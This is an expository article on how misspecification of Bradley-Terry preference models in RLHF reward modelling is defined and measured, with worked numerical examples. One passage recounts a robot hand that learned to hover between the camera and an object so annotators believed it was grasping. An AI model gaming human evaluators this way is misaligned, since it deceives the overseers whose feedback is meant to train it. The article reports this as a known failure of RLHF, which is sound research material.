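# Misspecification of preference models in reward modelling: how it is defined, measured and told apart from estimation error

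## Preference models and the human choices they describe

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response of a language model a single score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): they collect human judgements of responses, train the reward model to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks one. A comparison contains no score, so training needs a formula that connects scores to choices. This formula, called a preference model, has parameters to fit and gives the probability that a person chooses one response over another. If people do not choose according to the formula, the reward model stays wrong however many comparisons the developers collect. Statisticians call this misspecification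 and distinguish it from estimation error, which comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as developers collect more.

### From one comparison to a trained reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical comparison from its annotator guidelines. The prompt asks for a discussion of the benefits of renewable energy. Response 1 contrasts solar and wind power with exhaustible fossil fuels, and adds that a transition to renewables would improve public health by reducing air and water pollution. Response 2 also mentions hydro power, and emphasizes lower greenhouse gas emissions and resources for future generations. The guidelines mark Response 1 as better because it has more on the transition and its effects. The justification is tentative ("One could consider" Response 1 the better one), and a careful annotator might well prefer Response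 2.

Suppose an annotator picks Response 1. The training set gains a record with three parts: the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The reward model of Wang and colleagues is a large language model with one extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of a response into a number. The network processes the prompt with Response 1 and outputs a score $r(x, y_w)$, then does the same with Response 2 to give $r(x, y_l)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, converts any two such scores into a probability:

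$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the choice. With equal scores, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper that popularised the method, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

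Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Over $N$ records this means minimising the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose the untrained network gives Response 1 a score of 0.2 and Response 2 a score of 0.5. The formula then gives the annotator's choice of Response 1 a probability of 43%, and the record contributes 0.85 to the sum. Training raises Response 1's score relative to Response 2's, and the gradient on each score has size 0.57, which is one minus that probability. Once Response 1 leads by 1 point, the contribution has dropped to 0.31 and the gradient to 0.27. A record that the network already predicts with confidence therefore changes it very little.

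Some datasets start from rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The loss is the same as for data collected as pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to the renewable-energy prompt changes no probability, so the comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to a constant. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a physics answer therefore does not mean that people prefer the poem. The InstructGPT researchers set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to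 Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" for this reason. The term is a little loose, because doubling every score would raise a 73% probability of choosing a response to 88%.

### Other link functions

The logistic curve $\sigma$ is one option among many. The general form is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where the link function $F$ rises with the difference and satisfies $F(-d) = 1 - F(d)$, so that the two probabilities add up to one. Thurstone's model of 1927 uses the normal link: $F$ is $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution.

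Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one way to derive a link function. They suppose that each response has a fixed utility and that an annotator, drawn at random from a population, perceives that utility plus a personal bias. The annotator then picks whichever response seems better. All the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn, and the link function is the distribution of the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses. Normally distributed biases produce Thurstone's model. Independent biases from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with a common scale produce the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody observes the biases, so the choice between the two models depends largely on convenience and fit.

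The choice between a logistic and a normal link hardly matters when two responses have similar scores. If the normal curve is stretched to have the same slope at zero as the logistic curve, a response that leads by 1 point wins 73.1% of the time under the logistic link and 73.5% under the normal link. The links differ more when the lead is large. At a lead of 5 points, the worse response still wins about 67 times in 10,000 under the logistic link, but only about 9 times under the normal link.

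Real annotators may make more errors than either curve predicts. The 2017 paper assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that people make errors at a constant rate even when the better option is obvious. This changes the link to $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d)$, which never exceeds 95%. The paper does not explain the 10% figure. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a variant that fits the rate to data.

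### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Published lists of the assumptions differ in length. For instance, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity separately, though it follows from having one score per response and an increasing link function. Five assumptions are enough, and each is given here with a way it can fail.

- Each response has one score. A reader who prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity breaks this, because no three numbers can each exceed the next in a circle.
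- The link is logistic. An annotator who picks the worse response one time in twenty, however bad it is, breaks this.
- Judgements are independent. A labeler who ranks nine responses and misreads one of them distorts eight comparisons with a single mistake.
- Presentation order has no effect. An annotator who leans towards whichever response came last breaks this.
- One population shares one set of scores. Annotators who want brief answers and annotators who want thorough ones break this when their choices go into one dataset.

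The independence assumption differs from the others because the formula can still be correct for every single pair when judgements are correlated. The correlation instead changes how much can be learned from a dataset of a given size. In the InstructGPT paper, for example, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the pairs from all the rankings were shuffled together. Processing all the pairs from each ranking as a unit prevented this.

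The evidence for order effects is mixed. In the data of Wang and colleagues, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. They suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. Their data are consistent with both explanations. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and machine judges on multilingual data, tested order more directly by duplicating a random 10% of comparisons with the options swapped. It reports that human verdicts matched more than 90% of the time on average. The remaining mismatches, under 10%, include both order effects and ordinary inconsistency, so the order effect was small for those judges.

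### The true choice process

To call a preference model wrong, one needs something for it to be wrong about. That is the true choice process: the probability with which people in a stated population, shown a stated pair under stated conditions, choose each option. It presupposes no scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the corresponding quantity for a dataset. Take a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, $y$ and $y'$. Let $a$ be the probability that a record contains this prompt with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected, and $b$ the probability that it contains the same prompt and pair with the choice reversed. The quantity is then

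$$\omega = \frac{a}{a+b},$$

which is simply the share of the contests between $y$ and $y'$ that $y$ wins. The Bradley-Terry model can represent these shares exactly if, and only if, each response has a positive strength $h(x,y)$ such that the odds in every contest equal the ratio of the two strengths. The logarithm of the strength is then the score.

The definition depends heavily on the terms "stated population" and "stated conditions". Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. Half of the annotators care only about whether a response includes a worked example, and only A does. The other half care only about courtesy, and only C is rude. Each half follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a gap of 3 points wherever it sees a difference.

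| Comparison | Annotators who want an example | Annotators who want courtesy | Everyone pooled | Closest Bradley-Terry fit to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| B chosen over C | 50.0% | 95.3% | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| A chosen over C | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% |

The model is exactly right within each group but wrong for the pool. In the pool, the first two comparisons each have a probability of 72.6%, and multiplying their odds gives a probability of 87.6% for the third, but the true figure is 95.3%. (The last column assumes equal numbers of comparisons of each pair.) The people and their choices are the same in both cases, but the pooled description leaves out the annotator's group.

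Presentation order works in the same way. *DIAL* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that statisticians have long been able to add order to the Bradley-Terry model as a further variable. In the simplest version the probability becomes $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a fixed bonus for the response shown in a given position. Choices that violate the plain model can satisfy this one exactly. Reading time is another condition that may affect the choice. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over an average query, and they might have chosen differently if they had taken a minute.

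Data cleaning also changes which human choices a preference model describes. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks on which even the three most similar annotations differed widely, and then those whose average was zero. The remaining choices are on pairs where annotators roughly agree, and a model that fits these choices well may fit the discarded ones badly.

An ordinary reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input. It can't account for who the annotator was, the order in which the responses were shown or when the choice was made, so it can at best match human choices averaged over these factors, in the proportions found in the collected data. Hiring different annotators changes that average, even if no individual has changed their mind.

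### What people choose and what they value

A preference model can be used to predict what people will choose, or to recover what they value so that a language model can be trained towards it. Discussions of RLHF often conflate these two purposes. Misspecification concerns the first, so a preference model can be correctly specified and still fail to recover what people value.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people compared flat videos of a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because annotators could not tell this from grasping. A model that scored how much each clip looked like a grasp could have predicted the annotators' choices very well, even though they wanted an actual grasp.

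Pukdee and colleagues give a starker example, in which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly even though no person has chosen anything. A developer builds comparisons automatically, drawing every winner from a "good" text generator and every loser, independently, from a "bad" one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce it. A good fit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the scores measure human values.

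If annotators press the wrong button at a constant rate, the logistic link is wrong, but the scores may still put the responses in the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that the order is all one needs to pick the best response.

The second purpose is based on revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn what people want from what they do. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, cites Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this objection to annotation. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, may have no view and answer only because the task demands it, or may be reacting to wording and order. Choice frequencies alone do not distinguish these cases. Repeating the question does not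 always help, because an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative", when the developers meant something closer to "supportive", will give consistent answers to a different question from the one intended. Ghafouri and colleagues still think that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect stable preferences, and they expect problems mostly on contested and value-laden prompts.

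Some people who use the Bradley-Terry model do not claim that it accurately describes human values. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) remarks that the model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) treat reward models as targets for optimisation, not as accurate representations of what people value.

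### Why more data cures only one of the errors

With only twenty comparisons of each pair of responses in the table, the observed shares would differ from the true ones by chance, which would shift the fitted scores. This estimation error averages out with a million comparisons of each pair, and the fit settles on the best-fitting model, shown in the last column of the table. That model still gives 91.4% where the truth is 95.3%, and more comparisons would not close the gap. A larger network would not help either, because the fit could already use any three scores. The remaining error comes from the formula, and developers can remove it only by changing the formula or adding what it leaves out, in this case the annotator's group.

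In practice, misspecification and estimation error occur together. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical language-model dataset compares each response with just one other, once. A single choice of A over B is consistent with a true probability of choosing A of either 55% or 95%, so we can't tell from a poor prediction on such a pair whether the formula is wrong or there is too little data.

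## Distances between true choice probabilities and the best-fitting model

Even if a developer knew the true choice probability for every pair of responses, and so had no estimation error, those probabilities could still differ from any the Bradley-Terry model can produce. The size of the gap depends on the distance measure. Researchers use at least five measures, which give different weight to rarely compared pairs and to pairs in which one response is strongly preferred, and one measure can fall while another rises.

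### An order that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit

Suppose people comparing three responses to one prompt choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Majorities rank A first, B second and C last, with no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model still can't reproduce all three probabilities. Under the model, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Odds of 4 to 1 for each of those pairs give 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94.1%, instead of the true 70%.

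Changing the link function would not make the model fit. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines three grades of transitivity for cases where majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Weak transitivity requires that a majority also prefer A to C. Moderate transitivity requires this majority to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger. A model with one score per response and an increasing link always gives strong transitivity, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The example has only weak transitivity, so Thurstone's model cannot fit it either.

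Pooling alone can produce such figures, as with the annotators who wanted an example or courtesy. Suppose 70% of people rank the responses A, B, C, while 10% each rank them B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the pooled choices favour A over B exactly 80% of the time, B over C 80%, and A over C 70%. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that averaging people's transitive preferences can even produce intransitive ones.

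### The average divergence, and where training ends up

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a predicted probability $q$ serves when the true probability is $p$. For a choice between two options it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. To get a distance from the whole Bradley-Terry class, average the divergence over pairs and choose the scores that make the average smallest:

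$$\min_{r}\; \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\, D\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big).$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the true probability of choosing $i$ over $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that fall on that pair.

This distance has a special standing because ordinary training minimises it. With unlimited data, the average negative log-likelihood becomes

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\big[H(p_{ij}) + D\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)\big],$$

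where $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of the true choice. The lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) give the same decomposition for probability models in general. The entropy term does not contain the scores, so training can only reduce the divergence.

The econometrician Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, and that this limit is the member of the model class with the smallest divergence from the truth. He added that the limit may or may not be right for the parameters of interest, and that the standard tests on fitted parameters become invalid. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes this as a weaker kind of consistency, which requires only convergence to the best approximation. Even this can fail for some kinds of misspecification. For preference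 models, Makur and Singh (2025) prove in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* that a unique best fit exists if the comparison graph is connected, the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the scores are bounded, and the link function is suitably smooth, as the logistic and normal links are.

For the three responses, one can find the best-fitting model almost by hand. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that each response must win as often under the model as it does in truth. With one comparison of each pair, A wins 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 times on average, B wins once and C wins half a time. B therefore wins half of its contests, which places its score midway between the other two. If $d$ is the gap between neighbours, A's wins require

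$$\sigma(d) + \sigma(2d) = 1.5,$$

and the solution is $d = 0.756$.

| Comparison | True probability | Best-fitting model | Error (percentage points) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 80% | 68.1% | −11.9 | 0.036 |
| B chosen over C | 80% | 68.1% | −11.9 | 0.036 |
| A chosen over C | 70% | 81.9% | +11.9 | 0.042 |

The mean divergence is 0.038 nats. The three errors are equal in size because the model's underestimate of A's wins against B must be offset by an equal overestimate of A's wins against C, and similarly for the other responses.

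A developer who watched only the training loss would see it level off at 0.575. Of this, 0.537 is entropy, which no model could remove, and the other 0.038 is misspecification. This difference accumulates, so over 100 comparisons the observed choices are typically (by geometric mean) about 44 times as likely under the true probabilities as under the best-fitting model.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence on synthetic data. They took choice probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry model and perturbed them so that they no longer followed it but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. Models trained on samples from either set of probabilities converged towards those scores, but the pairwise probabilities stayed further from the true ones in the perturbed case. In the well-specified case, the error in the scores fell from 0.242 with 128 comparisons to 0.102 with 32,768, then only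 to 0.098 with 131,072. Quadrupling the data should roughly halve an error due only to sampling, so something else, perhaps the training procedure, was probably limiting the accuracy by then.

### Changing the comparisons changes the best fit

The best-fitting model depends partly on the weights $w_{ij}$ in the average, which come from the data collection. In the next table, the true probabilities stay at 80%, 80% and 70%, and only how often each pair comes up changes.

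| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Fit: A over B | Fit: B over C | Fit: A over C | Largest error (points) | Mean divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 68.1% | 68.1% | 81.9% | 11.9 | 0.038 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 72.3% | 18.2 | 0.017 |
| 5%, 47.5%, 47.5% | 46.2% | 76.4% | 73.6% | 33.8 | 0.015 |

In the last row the model ranks B above A, although people choose A over B four times out of five. This happens because C does better against A than against B, and most of the comparisons involve C. If the comparisons with C are split equally between A and B, the model ties A and B when one thirteenth of the data compares them directly, and ranks B higher when the share is smaller. The mean divergence is less than half its value under equal sampling, so the fit has improved by that measure even though the model now gets the best response wrong.

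Sampling every pair equally does not guarantee that the best response gets the highest score either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which models people who judge with limited attention, gives a case with three equally sampled pairs in which the fitted scores put B above A although A is the best on reflection. Something similar happens if A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. A is narrowly favoured over each rival, but with one comparison per pair B has more expected wins (1.35 against 1.10), and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by total wins when pairs are sampled equally. Whether ranking B first is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for, since B wins more often against a randomly chosen rival.

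If nobody compares A with C, the misfit can't be detected, because scores of 1.386, 0 and −1.386 reproduce both remaining probabilities exactly and the divergence is zero. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) shows more generally that if the comparisons contain no cycles, the model can fit any set of choice probabilities. The typical language-model dataset has no cycles, since each response appears in only one comparison. A neural network can still misfit such data because its shared parameters tie the scores of different responses together, but this misfit mixes the limits of the network with those of the formula.

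A perfect fit on the compared pairs also says little about the others. The fitted model in this last case gives A over C a probability of 94.1%, which is wrong by 24 points. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that predictions for uncompared pairs can be very unstable when the choices they rest on are nearly certain. In their example the data give $i$ over $k$ a probability of 99% and $k$ over $j$ a probability of 2%. Two trained models both match the second figure, but one learns 99.99% for the first and the other 98.01%, a deviation of about 1% either way. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives $i$ over $j$ a probability of 99.5% in one model and 50% in the other. (The paper prints 0.96 for the higher figure, but the formula gives 0.995, which makes the contrast a little stronger.)

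### Distances in probability

The divergence isn't easy to interpret, and several measures work with the probabilities directly. One is the Frobenius distance, which squares the error on each pair, adds up the squares and takes the root:

$$\min_{r}\; \Big(\sum_{(i,j)} \big(p_{ij} - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The sum includes each compared pair twice, once in each order. In the example, the minimum distance is 0.286, reached when neighbouring scores are 0.882 apart, which gives predictions of 70.7%, 70.7% and 85.4%. Training reaches different scores, at which the distance is 0.293. Makur and Singh (2025) prove that, for any link function that meets their conditions, the distance at the likelihood fit is at most a constant multiple of the true minimum, whatever the number of responses. One can therefore fit the model in the usual way and measure the distance there, except that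 their likelihood counts each compared pair once, however many judgements it received, while ordinary reward-model training counts every judgement.

An earlier paper avoids fitting altogether. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, turn the choice probabilities into a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random from response to response. From response $i$ it moves to response $j$ with a probability proportional to $m_{ij}$, the chance that $j$ beats $i$ when people see "$i$ against $j$". The chain drifts towards strong responses and in the long run spends a fraction $\pi_i$ of its time at each response $i$. Makur and Singh prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when two conditions do:

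$$\pi_i m_{ij} = \pi_j m_{ji} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{ij} + m_{ji} = 1.$$

The first condition is reversibility: the chain makes as many jumps from $i$ to $j$ as from $j$ to $i$. The second is that the order in which $i$ and $j$ appear does not affect the chance that $j$ wins. Together they give $m_{ij} = \pi_j/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, so the long-run fractions are the Bradley-Terry strengths.

In the example, the chain spends 60.4% of its time at A, 24.3% at B and 15.3% at C. Up to a common factor, it jumps from B to A at a rate of 0.195 and from A to B at a rate of 0.121. The net flow of 0.074 from B to A continues to C and then back to B, a circulation that a Bradley-Terry process does not have.

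Makur and Singh turn this into a distance. They define $\Delta_{ij} = (\pi_i + \pi_j)m_{ij} - \pi_j$, which is zero for every pair if and only if the model holds. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\frac{\big(\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}^2\big)^{1/2}}{\max_i \pi_i}$$

lies within constant factors of the Frobenius distance to the nearest Bradley-Terry model. In the example it equals 0.300, against a true minimum of 0.286. The constants do not grow with the number of responses, but the theorem has conditions. Every pair's probabilities must stay away from 0 and 1, the responses must appear in similar numbers of pairs, the long-run fractions must not differ too much, and the comparison graph must be well knit, with no large group of responses that only a few comparisons link to the rest. A dataset made of isolated pairs does not satisfy them.

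To compare datasets of different sizes, Makur and Singh divide the distance by $n$, the number of responses. When people have compared every pair, the result is close to the typical error per pair, but in a sparse dataset it is much smaller than that error. If each of 1,000 responses is compared with four others and the model is off by 12 percentage points on every one of those pairs, the divided distance is 0.008. A low value for a sparse dataset is therefore partly due to the missing pairs.

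A simpler measure is the largest error on any pair. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses it to define misspecification of level $\gamma$, meaning that no true probability differs from the model's by more than $\gamma$. In the example, no choice of scores can bring the largest error below 11.9 points, because raising the first two predictions above 68.1% would widen both score gaps and so push the third above 81.9%. The best fit under equal sampling achieves this minimum, but the fits in the other rows of the sampling table do not. The measure gives a guarantee for each pair, however rare, but a single odd pair among thousands is enough to determine its value.

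Seshadri and Ugander use total variation instead. They treat the pair that comes up and the response that wins as one joint outcome. The distance between two processes is then the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of these outcomes. They chose total variation because it has this simple interpretation and because other work on testing uses it. They find the Kullback-Leibler divergence harder to interpret, since its size relative to total variation depends on whether the discrepancy is spread out or concentrated in a few outcomes.

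If each of the three pairs in the example keeps its one-third share of the comparisons, the smallest total variation distance is 0.080. The nearest model matches the first two pairs exactly and puts the whole error, 24.1 points, on A against C. But Seshadri and Ugander's definition also allows the nearest process to present the pairs in different proportions. This lowers the distance to 0.067, with A and C compared only 27% of the time. The difference matters when comparing figures from different papers, because only the 0.080 measures a difference in choice probabilities alone.

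### Separating scores from cycles

All the measures so far give a single number for the misfit. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, describe a way to see its pattern as well. They represent the comparisons as a flow along the edges of the comparison graph. In the version that matches the Bradley-Terry model, the flow $X_{ij}$ from one response to another is the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$. If the model holds, the flow is a difference of scores, $s_i - s_j$, and it sums to zero around any loop, just as the climbs and descents on a round walk cancel. In the example the sum around the loop is

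$$X_{AB} + X_{BC} + X_{CA} = 1.386 + 1.386 - 0.847 = 1.925.$$

The method fits scores to the log-odds by least squares, weighting each pair by the number of people who compared it. The residual is cyclic. With equal weights, the surplus of 1.925 spreads evenly over the three edges.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Part explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.3863 | 0.7445 | 0.6418 |
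| B over C | 1.3863 | 0.7445 | 0.6418 |
| A over C | 0.8473 | 1.4891 | −0.6418 |
| Sum of squares | 4.5615 | 3.3260 | 1.2356 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes sum to the total, and the cyclic part accounts for 27% of it. "Cyclic" here means that the strengths of preference do not add up around a loop, which can happen without any majority cycle. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and take a large residual to mean that the data have no good overall ranking. That reading is too strong for this example, where the majorities agree perfectly with the order A, B, C despite the large cyclic share.

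With more than three responses, the cyclic part divides again. The curl part is the inconsistency within triples of responses whose three pairs people have all compared. The harmonic part is the inconsistency that shows up only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues draw a ring of six responses in which every compared triple is consistent but the preferences run in a circle around the whole ring. In their food example, gourmets' preferences might be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all gourmets prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Most of the inconsistency is then curl, and the ranking is reliable between the groups but not within them. The corresponding difference in reward modelling would be between a model that confuses two good answers and one that confuses a good answer with a bad one.

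The least-squares scores are close to those that training reaches. The gap between neighbours is 0.745 in the least-squares fit and 0.756 in the likelihood fit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* explains that when all choice probabilities are close to 50%, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to exactly this least-squares projection, with each pair weighted by how often it comes up, and so discards everything cyclic. If all the log-odds in the example were a tenth as large, both gaps would be 0.0745. Further from 50%, the two fits differ even under perfectly balanced sampling. Okahara and colleagues attribute this to maximum likelihood making its approximation after the nonlinear link function has converted the log-odds into probabilities. They conclude that one should not measure intransitivity as a departure from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, because the fitted scores already include some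 of it. The distortion is under 2% in this example, but stronger preferences can make it larger.

Their own model estimates the two parts together from binary choices. The log-odds for each pair are the sum of a score difference, a cyclic term and a term for measured attributes of the pair. A prior distribution pulls the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data support them. The model gives a range of plausible values for each part instead of a single residual. They also assume that a preference exists for every pair, including pairs no one compared. This makes the graph complete, so the harmonic part vanishes and scores and curl describe all the preferences.

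*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead uses the least-squares projection to define the quantity it estimates. Its scores are the projection of the true log-odds with all pairs weighted equally, and they remain meaningful when the Bradley-Terry model is false. Because the weights don't depend on the data, collecting more comparisons of one pair makes the estimate more precise without changing the target. In ordinary training, the extra comparisons would change the target too.

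### Near-certain choices, wrong links and order effects

The measures differ most on lopsided pairs. Suppose the model predicts 50.9% for one pair where the truth is 50%, and 99.9% for another where the truth is 99%. Both errors are 0.9 percentage points, so the Frobenius distance, the largest error and total variation (with the pairs equally common) weight them equally. The divergence is 0.00016 nats for the first and 0.014 nats for the second, about 87 times as much. On the log-odds scale the errors are 0.04 and 2.31. The Hodge decomposition squares these, so the second counts roughly 4,000 times as much as the first.

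There are arguments for both treatments. If a model assigns 99.9% to one option, it predicts one upset in a thousand choices, and if people actually produce ten, the error matters to anyone who relies on the model's confidence. But log-odds are hardest to estimate near certainty, and they are infinite for a pair that people always decide the same way. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* truncates extreme probabilities for this reason. The cyclic share of a dataset with many lopsided pairs can then depend heavily on the truncation threshold.

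A wrong link function affects all five measures if the comparison graph has loops, but usually less than a real inconsistency does. In the 2017 experiments, the link assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time. If the three responses have true gaps of 2, 2 and 4, this link gives choice probabilities of 84.3%, 84.3% and 93.4%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model misses each of them by 2.1 points under equal sampling, and the cyclic share of the log-odds is 1.3%. The true gaps contain no cycle, so converting the probabilities back into gaps with the correct link gives a cyclic part of exactly zero. Okahara and colleagues say that the decomposition does not depend on the link, which is true once the gaps are known, but calculating the gaps from choice probabilities requires a link. A small cyclic share can therefore come from either a mild inconsistency or a wrong link. A share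 as large as 27%, in a case that violates strong transitivity, cannot come from a wrong link.

No measure can detect order effects if the data do not record the order. For example, suppose two responses are equally good, but people choose the first one shown 60% of the time. If each response comes first equally often, the pooled probability is 50% and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Recording the order would show that the model's probabilities are off by 10 percentage points, a divergence of 0.020 nats. If one response always comes first, the model also fits perfectly, but with a spurious gap of 0.41 between the scores.

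Makur and Singh's Markov chain keeps "A against B" and "B against A" separate. They prove that a weighted version of their squared distance splits exactly into two terms, the first measuring the failure of reversibility and the second the failure of the condition $m_{ij} + m_{ji} = 1$. For the two equally good responses, the entire distance falls in the second term, and for A, B and C it falls in the first. The separation is less clean when responses differ in quality, because a constant bonus for the first position then also slightly violates reversibility. The Hodge decomposition cannot show an order effect, because it requires the flow from $i$ to $j$ to be the negative of the flow from $j$ to $i$, which means averaging over the two orders first.

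| Measure | Value in the example (equal sampling) | Unit | Effect of sampling frequencies | Weight on near-certain choices | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.038 | Nats per comparison | Frequent pairs count more | High | Predicting what training converges to and how much loss will remain |
| Frobenius distance | 0.286 (0.095 after division by $n$) | Probability | Each compared pair counts equally | Same as other choices | Building statistical tests; with recorded order, separating order effects |
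| Largest error on any pair | 0.119 | Probability | None, once a pair is in the data | Same as other choices | Guarantees that cover rare pairs |
| Total variation | 0.067 (0.080 with fixed shares) | Probability | Frequent pairs count more | Same as other choices | Proving how much data any test needs |
| Cyclic share of squared log-odds | 27% | None | Depends on the chosen weights | Very high | Locating inconsistencies within triples or around longer loops |

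## Distances between learned and true rewards, and the effect on decisions

Developers use a reward model to change what a language model writes, so an error in the reward model's choice probabilities matters only if it leads to worse responses. Judging whether it does requires assuming a true reward, a score for how much people value each response, which is not part of the true choice process. The Bradley-Terry model then assumes that the log-odds of people's choices equal differences in true reward. When their choices depart from this, the reward model learns a reward that differs from the true one. The harm depends only loosely on the size of the departure, as three small cases show.

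If the true scores of two responses differ by 0.02, the formula predicts that people choose the better one 50.5% of the time. If they actually choose it 49.5% of the time, the learned gap is −0.02 and the reward model ranks the worse response first. This error of one percentage point reverses the decision, although choosing the worse response lowers the true score by only 0.02.

Suppose an excellent, a mediocre and a dreadful response have true scores of 0.6, 0 and −6.9. The formula predicts that people choose the mediocre response over the dreadful one 99.9% of the time, but because of occasional slips they do so only 99.0% of the time. (They choose the excellent response over the dreadful one 99.4% of the time instead of 99.9%.) The learned score of the dreadful response is then −4.6. A developer has to choose between a language model that always gives the mediocre response and one that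 gives the excellent response nine times in ten and the dreadful one otherwise. The second model averages 0.08 by the learned reward but −0.15 by the true reward, so the learned reward wrongly ranks it above the first model, which averages 0 by both. The learned scores are in the correct order, which Sun and colleagues argued is all one needs to pick the best response. But comparing two language models also requires the sizes of the gaps between scores, because a language model produces a range of responses.

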